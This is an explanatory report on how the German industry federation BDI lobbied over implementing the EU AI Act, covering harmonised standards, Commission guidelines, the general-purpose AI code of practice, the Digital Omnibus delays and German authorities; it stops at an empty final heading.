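# The BDI and the implementation of the EU AI Act: standards, guidelines, the general-purpose AI code and German authorities

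## The BDI and what the AI Act left to be decided later

The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) is the umbrella association of German industry and closely related services. After the European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024, the BDI turned to the texts and bodies that would put the law into practice. The Act sets duties in broad terms and left much of the detail to be settled later by technical standards, European Commission guidelines, a code of practice for the makers of general-purpose AI models, and the authorities that each member state names. These can matter as much to a company as the Act's own wording, because they determine what it has to test and document, and who will check.

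### Whom the BDI represents

Companies cannot join the BDI directly. According to the BDI's *Members* page, its members are trade associations, each the main representative of a whole industrial or service sector in Germany. In its entry in the Lobbyregister, the Bundestag's public register of lobbyists (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), the BDI says it speaks for 38 sector associations with more than 100,000 companies and about eight million employees in Germany. It has about 170 permanent staff and works from Berlin, Brussels, Beijing and Washington.

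The BDI has its head office in Berlin. It has had a Brussels office since 1958, which it shares with the employers' confederation BDA. In *A globalised world asks for work to be interconnected across nations*, the BDI said it had 20 staff of its own there and stressed its work through BusinessEurope, the European umbrella organisation for national business federations. Both offices have work to do on the AI Act, because the standards, guidelines and code are European matters, while the federal government and the Bundestag choose the German authorities.

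In its lobby register entry, the BDI reported 38.75 full-time lobbying posts and lobbying costs of between €9,550,001 and €9,560,000 for 2025. The entry lists 182 legislative projects, including tax law, railway funding and lorry drivers' licences. Because the figures cover all of the BDI's lobbying and the register requires only an annual total, nobody outside the BDI can work out what it spent on the AI Act.

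The BDI reported 32 members in the register for 1 January 2026, but its self-description in the same document gives 38 associations. The difference is probably due to a working group of six associations that share a membership. This is an inference and does not fit perfectly, because excluding all six gives 32, while counting them as one member gives 33. The BDI also seems to have changed how it counts members. Its May 2024 register entry (Lobbyregister, 2024) gives 39 members for the end of 2023, and an older BDI members page also gave 39 associations, including the six.

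### How the Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), by Tristan Marcelin of its research service, describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products; the large language models behind chatbots are the usual example.

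The Act sorts AI systems into roughly four levels. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some others, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency duties towards their users. The many remaining systems face almost no new obligations.

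A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I lists existing EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which originally included machinery, along with lifts, toys and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the duties apply mainly through the sector's own law.

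The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. For example, if a company builds forklifts with a camera and a vision model that triggers the emergency brake when a person steps into the truck's path, that company is the provider and the warehouse that buys the truck is the deployer. Whether the law requires an outside assessment of such a system can depend on how the model learns, because the EU's Machinery Regulation singles out safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". This example assumes that an outside assessment is required.

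The duties were to arrive in stages. Grass, in *Status Update*, a set of slides on Germany's implementation of the Act, gave the original timetable:

| Original date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for Annex III high-risk systems |
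| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the two dates on which the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

### Who fills the gaps, and with what force

The day before the Act entered into force, Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, warned in Bitkom's *Ab morgen gilt die neue KI-Regulierung in allen EU-Staaten* (2024) that many questions were still unsettled at national and European level. The Bankenverband's June 2024 paper on the demands of German business, *Die Forderungen der deutschen Wirtschaft zur Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2024), had already listed a national implementing law, guidelines from the Commission and its AI Office, and European standards as still to come.

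**Standards.** The forklift builder has to ensure that its vision model is accurate enough for its purpose. The Act gives no figure for how many pedestrians the camera may miss, and no test procedure for poor light or a person half hidden by boxes. It leaves such methods to harmonised standards. According to Amirifar and Collot's *Bridging legislation and innovation*, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was in force. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes them.

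Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, but doing so gives them a legal advantage. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it has a presumption of conformity. An authority that disagrees then has to show why. Without the standard, the system's builder must argue from the text of the law alone, and its test laboratory has no agreed criteria to test against.

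When standards come late, therefore, companies have the same legal duty but lack the easiest way to prove compliance. Bitkom's *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024) warned of longer legal uncertainty and higher compliance costs. Bitkom is close to the BDI (Wintergerst is also a BDI vice-president), so this is hardly an independent check on the BDI's view. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimated that adopting a single standard takes six to twelve months. The estimate drew on interviews with 23 AI providers, which have an interest in longer deadlines, but even six months leaves little room if a standard appears only months before the rules apply.

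In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, two European trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), describe a forklift much like the one in this example. The system fails to recognise a colleague, the brake never engages, and there is no record from which the driver could establish the cause. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee. A standard can tell the builder how to keep a log, but only the law can oblige the builder to keep one.

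A builder needs to know whether its model is high-risk before it turns to any standard. For example, a camera that assists a human driver could count as a safety component or as a convenience added to the ordinary brake. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the law, and the Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for those on high-risk classification. Guidelines bind neither companies nor courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final word on what the Act means. In practice, however, a company that departs from them should expect a dispute with its supervisory authority.

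Late guidelines force the builder to choose between preparing for the full set of high-risk duties, which may waste money, and waiting, which risks having to redo a finished product. The Bankenverband paper asked for prompt guidelines with checklists and step-by-step instructions. Ståhl and Romani fear that a narrower reading of "safety component" in the guidelines would remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk class.

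The code of practice is for providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, and these experts drafted the code with comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary. Google, for example, announced in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it would sign, but repeated its concern that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. A provider that signs can cite the code as evidence that it meets its duties under the Act. Providers that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in another way.

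If the forklift's builder trained a small network only to detect people, the code is irrelevant. If it adapted another company's general-purpose vision model, it needs to know that model's limits and how its maker tested it, and the code influences how much of this the maker writes down and passes on. The final code was due by 2 May 2025, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but it came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began instead of three months. The delay mostly affected model providers, but it also left companies further down the chain without a clear idea of what information they could expect from their suppliers.

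**National law.** The fourth gap is the only one that governments fill with binding law. Each member state must name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority (poklaszlo, *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level*, 2024). The market surveillance authority checks systems on the market and can order corrections or impose fines. The notifying authority approves the outside bodies that assess products. If a country has several market surveillance authorities, it must make one of them the single point of contact (*Who Oversees AI in the EU*, 2025).

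A German statute cannot change the technical requirements for the forklift, because an EU regulation applies directly. The statute determines which authorities inspect the builder, answer its questions and fine it. If the statute is late, the builder's duties still begin on the European date, but the builder may have no official contact and may struggle to find a test body approved to assess AI. Certification of a safe forklift could then be delayed. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline, and its bill was still before parliament in March 2026.

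The forklift example describes the law as machine builders faced it when the BDI wrote the papers listed below, but the law has since changed. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety and standardisation commission KAN, reports that under the Digital Omnibus, requirements for high-risk AI in machinery are to be set only in the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani give August 2028 as the Commission's deadline for adding them.

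### The BDI's position before adoption

The BDI had argued about many of these points while the Act was still a draft. In September 2023, during the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, it published *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, which goes through the draft article by article and marks whose version German industry preferred. The BDI assumed that only ideas already in one of the three institutions' versions could still enter the law, so the paper is a poor guide to what the BDI would have written itself.

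The BDI welcomed the risk-based approach but feared that the high-risk class would cover too much and that the Act would overlap with other EU law on data, cybersecurity and product safety. For AI in regulated products, it wanted the high-risk label only where the AI directly influences the safety-relevant elements that make outside certification necessary. The forklift's braking model would probably have met that test, but a model that only predicts when the truck needs servicing would not. The BDI also warned that a rigid duty of human oversight could amount to a ban on some automated uses, because certain processes run too fast for a person to step in. Emergency braking is one such process.

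The BDI wanted responsibility for general-purpose models, which the drafts still called foundation models, to lie with whoever determines a system's intended purpose. It argued that the maker of a model often cannot know the risks of uses that others will invent. That is true of many risks, but the rule would also have shifted work to companies that build on other firms' models, including many that the BDI represents. To soften this effect, the BDI asked for limited duties on model makers to share the information these companies need.

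It also urged legislators to drop the public summary of copyrighted training data as unworkable. German business was divided on this. The Bankenverband paper of the following year called the Act's duties to provide evidence on copyright decisive for rights holders. The final Act kept the summary and gave model providers duties of their own.

In a short joint position of July 2023, BDI and BDA (2023) also asked for a transition period of 36 months instead of the planned 24, and perhaps 48 for high-risk AI in regulated products. They argued that companies, test bodies and authorities needed that long to put standards into practice and build up expertise. By September the BDI was calling 36 months "the absolute minimum". The Act as adopted allowed 24 months for most rules and 36 for AI in Annex I products, so only the product rules met the BDI's minimum, and they fell short of the 48 months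 it had suggested.

### The implementation papers, 2024 to 2026

From July 2024 the BDI wrote about carrying out the law. Polina Khubbeeva, who edited the September 2023 paper, is a named author, editor or contact on at least five of these eight:

- 29 July 2024: a paper on national implementation of the AI Act and the Data Act, sent to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and three ministries, according to the Lobbyregister's *Nationale Durchführung von AI-Act und Data Act* (2026).
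- 31 March 2025: *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
- July 2025: *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*; the date comes from a later BDI statement to the Bundestag by Dose (2026).
- 23 September 2025: *AI meets industry*, jointly with the French employers' federation MEDEF.
- 10 October 2025: a BDI statement on the ministry draft of the German implementing act.
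- 23 February 2026: the BDI's position on the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- 10 March 2026: *Digital Fitness Check*, a BDI paper on the EU's digital rules as a whole.
- 13 March 2026: a BDI statement on the government bill for the German implementing act.

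## Late harmonised standards and the demand for more time

The BDI's most persistent request on the AI Act was that the high-risk rules should not apply until companies had the harmonised standards and enough time to adopt them. The standards were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules, though by less than the BDI wanted.

### How a standard gets its legal effect

JTC 21 drafts the standards once CEN and CENELEC have accepted a request from the Commission. About 200 people registered for the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

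Each draft then goes to a public enquiry. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national standards bodies had 12 weeks from 30 October 2025 to vote and comment on the draft quality management standard. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including ETUC and the consumer body ANEC, could comment but not vote. Normally the committee then revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote.

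A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission does so only after reviewing whether the text accurately reflects the Act.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its revised request. By following the quality management standard, the forklift builder shows that it organises its development properly, but not that the camera recognises people in poor light.

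Standards also spare some manufacturers an outside assessment. Certain product laws let a company assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a company whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied AI standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's requirements on the system. A toy maker that had applied standards for everything except cybersecurity would therefore have to hire a notified body, an officially approved outside assessor.

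### Missed deadlines

According to slides on the website of the Council of the EU, the Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the harmonised standards. They missed that deadline, and the Commission moved it to August 2026, the month in which the rules for Annex III systems were to start. Meeting the new deadline would still have left companies no time to adopt the standards, and the slides already projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

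In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passed the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but the published standard may still contain a gap that a consumer group found during the enquiry.

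The quality management standard, EN 18286, seems to have taken the longer route anyway, because the entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation, the first for an AI Act standard, on 19 October, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

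Other central standards were well behind schedule. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the cybersecurity draft both went to public enquiry only in May 2026. For the cybersecurity draft, this was more than eight months after the due date in its record, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, which gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

The Commission cited EN 18286 about eleven and a half months after its enquiry began and about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, it would cite the risk management and cybersecurity standards in roughly April 2027. Given the delays so far, this estimate is probably optimistic.

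### Testing the BDI's argument

The BDI (2026) made its fullest case for delay in its February 2026 position on the Digital Omnibus. It wrote that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, each of which typically takes at least 12 months to implement. The Commission's proposal could leave six months between finished standards and binding duties for Annex III systems, which the BDI considered too short. It added that notified bodies for cars, machinery and medical devices were already at capacity.

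The figure of 35 is an upper limit, and the BDI gave no list to check it against. The Act sets out its requirements for high-risk systems in seven articles and those for quality management in an eighth. A company with one product would probably need one or two standards for each article, plus some supporting documents. A manufacturer with many kinds of AI could need many more, but 35 is unlikely to be typical.

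Twelve months is plausible, but the BDI's minimum is the top of the six-to-twelve-month range given on the OECD's AI policy site.

Companies can also adopt several standards in parallel and start with drafts, though they may have to redo some work. The quality management draft was open for comment nine months before publication. But Smith pointed out that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act, so a company can hardly complete its quality system before it knows what the standards on risk and cybersecurity require. A small firm may also have only two engineers to work on all the standards. The date of the last important standard therefore matters more than the number of standards.

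On this reasoning, the BDI was right about the six months. Even on the lowest estimate, adopting one standard would take the whole period, leaving no time for delays or an outside assessment.

Companies can legally comply without any standards, but missing standards are a greater obstacle for some Annex I products than for most Annex III systems. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may currently need an outside assessment. A provider of recruitment software can assess its own product against the text of the law and sell it, though it bears the risk that an authority will disagree. Without standards, the toy maker in the earlier example loses its right to self-assessment.

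The BDI's point about test bodies also mainly concerns Annex I. The BDI gave no figures on their workload, and cars, one of its three examples, fall under Section B, where the Act's own assessment procedure does not apply directly. Still, the final amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that the late arrival of national conformity assessment systems caused part of the burden on companies.

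Their remedy was to let notified bodies already approved under product laws in Section A assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. Recital 18, part of the law's explanatory preamble, limits this power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the Annex I rules begin. The binding article is less clear, because it only requires these bodies to apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. The BDI had asked for a simpler way to extend existing approvals and for the removal of approval codes based on types of AI technology, but the codes stayed in the law.

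### From a linked date to a fixed one

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop", but the Commission refused a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The companies included Siemens, ASML, Philips and Mistral (Euronews, 2025).

Twelve days later the BDI (2025) published *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*. In the summary, it asked for at least 24 more months for both Annex I and Annex III, with transition periods linked to the availability of standards. In the main text, it asked simply for 24 months each. The BDI also wanted the Commission to postpone or ease implementation of EU digital law as a whole until 36 months after standards were available. Bitkom had already warned in 2024 about the effects of late standards.

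Opinion in Brussels shifted that autumn. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. He also said the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*, a Danish Council presidency note of 23 September confirmed that the standards were late, but governments disagreed on whether that justified a pause.

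The BDI's joint paper with MEDEF, *Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU* (copy on a MEDEF website), has the same date. It does not ask for a 24-month delay or make any other request about the timing of the AI Act or its standards. The two federations asked for a lean legal framework and uniform implementation, and criticised the requirement to ensure staff training in AI, a duty the EU later softened.

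On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, under which the Annex III rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support for compliance was available, and the Annex I rules twelve months after. If no such decision came in time, the rules would apply on fixed final dates. In February 2026 the BDI rejected this "dual mechanism" because the Commission could trigger it alone and companies could not plan around it. It asked instead for a fixed 24-month delay, with a matching delay for fines, and repeated the demand in March in its *Digital Fitness Check* (BDI 2026).

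In the dates below, the BDI's 24 months run from the original deadlines. The 36-month row assumes that the last main standards are available in April 2027.

| Text | Annex III systems | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act as adopted in 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| BDI, July 2025: at least 24 months | 2 August 2028 or later | 2 August 2029 or later |
| BDI, July 2025: 36 months after standards | about April 2030 | about April 2030 |
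| Commission, November 2025 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| BDI, February 2026: fixed 24 months | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2029 |
| Omnibus as adopted in 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The BDI asked for a link to standards in July and opposed one in February, but its aim changed much less than its method. The link in its July summary came on top of a 24-month minimum, so it could only delay the rules further. Under the Commission's version, which had a latest date but no comparable minimum, an early decision could only bring the rules forward.

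How much this mattered depends on what the Commission would have accepted as sufficient support. If it had waited until April 2027 for the main standards, the Annex III rules would have started in October 2027, less than two months before the final date. But the proposal also allowed the Commission to count guidelines and common specifications, which could have come sooner. The BDI's objection was reasonable on this point, because companies could have had to comply before the standards were ready.

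The adopted law sets fixed dates with no trigger, as the BDI wanted in February. It grants a delay of 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, while the BDI wanted 24 months for each. The legislators gave the late standards as one of their reasons for the delay. So many companies and governments were pressing for more time that it is impossible to isolate the BDI's influence on the result.

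If companies need 12 months after the last main standard, as the BDI argued, the rules should start in about April 2028. By that measure, the adopted Annex III date is four or five months too early, while the Annex I date leaves around three months to spare. The 12-month argument alone therefore doesn't justify the BDI's demand for August 2029. A further reason might be that the Commission must now request additional standards that combine the AI Act with individual product laws, and these will take longer. Another delay at JTC 21 would also strengthen the BDI's case.

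The BDI had predicted that the ordinary legislative procedure would be too slow, and wanted Parliament to adopt the new dates separately. Instead, the EU separated the whole AI proposal from its wider digital package and fast-tracked it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (itcko, *EU AI Omnibus*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, so the BDI's prediction was wrong. Companies had still spent the spring preparing for duties that might not begin in August.

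### The demand to merge Annex I

The BDI linked its request for more time to a change in how the Act treats regulated products. In February 2026 it proposed merging Sections A and B of Annex I and applying the Section B approach to all the products they cover. Requirements for AI in lifts, toys or medical devices would then apply only once the EU had written them into the law for each sector. The merger could have delayed the requirements for these products by much more than 24 months, with no fixed end date.

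The July 2025 paper was less consistent. In one passage the BDI asked to exclude Annex I products from the Act, and in another to merge the annex's two sections. Exclusion would have left open whether a sector got any AI rules at all. The BDI also wanted to prevent sectoral laws from setting stricter AI requirements than the Act.

The BDI's main reason was duplication. Manufacturers already test and document their products under sector laws, and the new AI standards might conflict with the standards they already use. The BDI added that Annex I products pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights. This is a fair point about forklifts, but the Act also protects health and safety, and a diagnostic system that works less well for some patients raises concerns about both health and fundamental rights.

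The BDI's own example of the car industry weakens the proposal. Cars are already in Section B, yet the BDI warned in its July paper that adding AI Act requirements to vehicle approval law would also mean double regulation. Moving a product to Section B therefore postpones the dispute over duplicate requirements until someone drafts the sector's rules.

In a press release during the final negotiations in spring 2026, the BDI focused on machinery. Its deputy director general, Holger Lösch, called for the AI Act to exclude applications already covered by machinery law. He also said longer transition periods must not become "a political pressure tool through overly tight timelines".

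The legislators moved only one product group, machinery, from Section A to Section B. This gives machine builders no extra time, because the equivalent requirements in the Machinery Regulation must also apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards under that regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The forklift builder will therefore have a single main law to follow but is still waiting for JTC 21 to finish its standards.

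For the rest of Section A, the European Union chose a narrower solution. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip individual AI Act duties because a product law already gives equal protection. The legislators did not accept that the two sets of rules simply duplicate each other. They argued that the AI Act covers problems such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour, and that companies can add checks for these to their existing risk and quality systems.

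### The case against delay

The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, called the stop-the-clock debate a "vicious circle" in which the prospect of a pause can lead member states themselves to delay. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* quoted this from the group's report on a round table in September 2025. Some governments at the round table supported suspending the high-risk duties because the standards were late, but said a pause should be limited and targeted.

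Making the law's application depend on finished standards creates a similar problem inside JTC 21. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and those companies have less reason to hurry if late standards also delay the law. This is an argument against the BDI's July 2025 proposal, but not against the fixed date it asked for later.

Consumer groups also have an interest in finished standards. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which had worked on EN 18286 from the start, said the standard would give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or misleading AI. Faster work could help both consumers and industry, but only if outside groups can still influence the text. In October 2026 the Commission proposed speeding up European standardisation and giving smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards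 development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The next month the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work on AI standards more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Delay also affects people differently under the two annexes. Machinery law still protects a warehouse worker near an AI-controlled forklift during the delay. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system can turn to data protection and anti-discrimination law, but no product law requires that system to be tested before it is sold. The BDI asked for the same 24 months in both cases, although its best arguments, about overlapping laws and scarce test bodies, concern products. Civil society groups were still pressing EU leaders for full enforcement in November 2026, according to *The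 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Some effects of the delay will last beyond the new deadlines. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and new units of the same model share the exemption. The BDI supported this reading and wanted it in the binding text, but the legislators left the detail about new units in a recital. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

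## The Commission's guidelines and the code for general-purpose models

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which software counts as an AI system under the AI Act and which uses of AI the Act bans. A code of practice and further guidelines for general-purpose models followed in July 2025. There is little public record of the BDI's involvement in the February guidelines, but a year later it tried to change the definition of AI itself. The BDI opposed the code of practice while the code was still a draft.

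### What counts as AI, and what is banned at work

The consultation on the February guidelines ran from 13 November to 11 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on AI Act prohibitions and AI system definition* (2024). The Commission mainly wanted practical examples, because the Act had already fixed the legal concepts. German associations could also contribute through the economy ministry in Berlin. The ministry asked the German bar association and others for examples, as the bar association reported in the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Leitlinien durch EU-Kommission zu der Definition von KI-Systemen* (2024).

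No BDI submission to the consultation appears to be public. The BDI sent four federal ministries a paper on AI the day the consultation closed, but according to the Lobbyregister its aim was to stop a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. It is therefore unknown whether the BDI influenced the February guidelines.

Both sets of guidelines came slightly late, after the bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. The Commission published those on the bans on 4 February, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page of Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), and those on the definition of AI systems on 6 February (Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its 'guidelines' for defining 'artificial intelligence systems'*).

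The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split Article 3(1) of the Act into seven elements. An AI system

- runs on machines;
- works with some degree of autonomy;
- may adapt after deployment;
- pursues explicit or implicit objectives;
- infers from its input how to generate outputs;
- produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
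- can influence physical or virtual environments through them.

Whether software counts as an AI system depends mainly on whether it infers. Software infers if its builders used machine learning, or if it reasons from knowledge that human experts encoded, as older medical expert systems did. Software that only carries out rules written by people does not infer.

The Commission also excluded some software that infers only in a narrow way, such as machine learning that speeds up an established physics simulation, or a shop's sales forecast based on averages. The boundary is hard to draw in a factory, for example when a machine builder wants to predict bearing failures from vibration. A neural network trained on past failures is AI, while a fixed alarm limit is not. It is unclear whether logistic regression, a simple statistical method, counts. The Commission placed it outside the definition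 where it serves traditional optimisation, and treated many years of established use as a sign that a method is basic data processing, but the builder's model would still learn from data.

The BDI had foreseen this kind of dispute. In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, it complained that one draft definition covered practically any computer program and asked for the definition's limits to be set in the binding article. The limits instead appear in a recital and in non-binding guidelines.

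For employers, the most important ban is probably the one on emotion recognition at work. It was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal and has two limited exceptions, for medical and safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban also covers recruitment and probation periods (HCAMag, *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*). It applies only to systems that use biometric data such as faces or voices (law firm Lewis Silkin, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*, 2025). It therefore does not cover software that judges an email's mood from its wording alone.

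A recital of the Act classes fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, so a crane maker may sell a camera that warns when the operator is falling asleep. A factory that used the same camera to score how bored its assembly workers look would break the law.

### The proposal to make adaptivity essential

In February 2026 the BDI proposed amending Article 3 to make adaptivity an essential characteristic of AI. It said adaptivity includes the capacity to adjust "parameters or behaviour in response to environmental changes or new input data". It wanted to distinguish AI from static software components that product law already governs. In 2023 the BDI had asked for a definition based on "learning capability", which a model could satisfy by learning before it is sold. The new wording seems to require that a model can still change after it is sold.

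A camera that inspects metal castings for cracks can use a neural network that its maker trained on labelled photographs of sound and cracked parts and then froze, so that nothing the camera sees on the production line changes the model. Such a camera currently counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act. The European Commission lists image classifiers trained on labelled pictures among its examples of AI, and explains that the word "may" in the Act makes adaptation after deployment optional.

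Under the BDI's wording, whether the camera counts as AI depends on what it means to adjust behaviour. The Commission describes an adapted system as one that may give a different result for the same input. The camera's frozen network would give the same photograph the same score in January and in June, so by this test the camera would no longer count as AI. This narrow reading is more likely than a broad one in which the camera adjusts its behaviour by rejecting cracked parts and passing sound ones. The broad reading would also include thermostats, because they respond to their input, so it could not separate AI from static software.

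Automatic exposure could add to the confusion, because a camera that changes its settings with the light in the factory hall adjusts parameters to its environment, whether or not it contains a neural network.

Little would change in practice for the camera's maker, since a system that only sorts castings is unlikely to be high-risk. However, the definition applies to the whole Act. Recruitment software, the forklift's braking model and a camera that reads workers' faces can all run on frozen networks. If the definition excluded such networks, the maker of the face-reading camera could escape the ban on emotion recognition by freezing its model, because the bans apply only to AI systems. A provider could also retrain its model every month and sell each version as a new static product.

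The BDI has a reasonable point about testing. A frozen model will respond to a given image in use as it did in the test laboratory, while a model that keeps learning may not. The Machinery Regulation already singles out self-evolving safety components for this reason. This difference is a reason to test adaptive systems more strictly, but it does little to justify exempting all the others. A frozen network can still miss a type of crack that was absent from its training pictures, or reject job applicants unfairly.

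The BDI's proposed amendment also conflicts with its earlier position. In 2023, the BDI called compatibility with the definitions of bodies such as the OECD "paramount" for companies that operate internationally. The OECD treats adaptiveness as varying between AI systems, so the amendment would have moved the EU away from the OECD's definition.

CAIDP Europe, part of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, took the opposite position in the 2024 consultation. Its proposed definition required neither adaptiveness nor inference and would have covered the camera and much conventional software. The EU adopted neither proposal, and the Digital Omnibus left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

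### Drafting the code

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the code included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000.

The first draft of the code appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) wrote in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* that conflicting interests and growing political pressure were by then overshadowing the debate. The third draft was expected in mid-February but came out on 11 March 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. Participants had until 30 March to comment in writing.

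The BDI published its paper on the code on 31 March, one day after that deadline. Only a three-sentence summary seems to be public. In it the BDI praised the Commission's intention but wrote that the draft imposed "highly demanding and costly reporting and compliance burdens", especially on industrial use of AI. It feared for innovation and investment, and said the draft gave too little guidance on how to comply with the Act. The summary does not list any measures that the BDI wanted to delete or change.

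The complaint concerns industrial users, although the code is meant for companies that provide models. A carmaker that only buys access to a language model has nothing to sign or report under the code, but it could still face higher prices or later releases in Europe as a result. It could also become a provider itself by fine-tuning a model, meaning training it further on the company's own data. In March 2025 it was unclear how much fine-tuning that would take, so the BDI was right that guidance was missing.

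Other industry groups made similar complaints in more detail. Twelve digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and said its reporting duties were too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In May, the internet providers' association EuroISPA (2025) published a joint industry statement that presented the final code as a chance for the Commission to keep its promise of simpler rules. There is no public evidence that the BDI signed either text.

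Companies that build on other firms' models also had reason to like the draft, because they depend on what model makers disclose. The BDI had asked for limited information duties in 2023 for the same reason. *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, by the German appliedAI Institute for Europe, welcomed the draft on behalf of start-ups, smaller firms and public bodies, which the institute wants to help comply more quickly and cheaply.

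### What the final code requires

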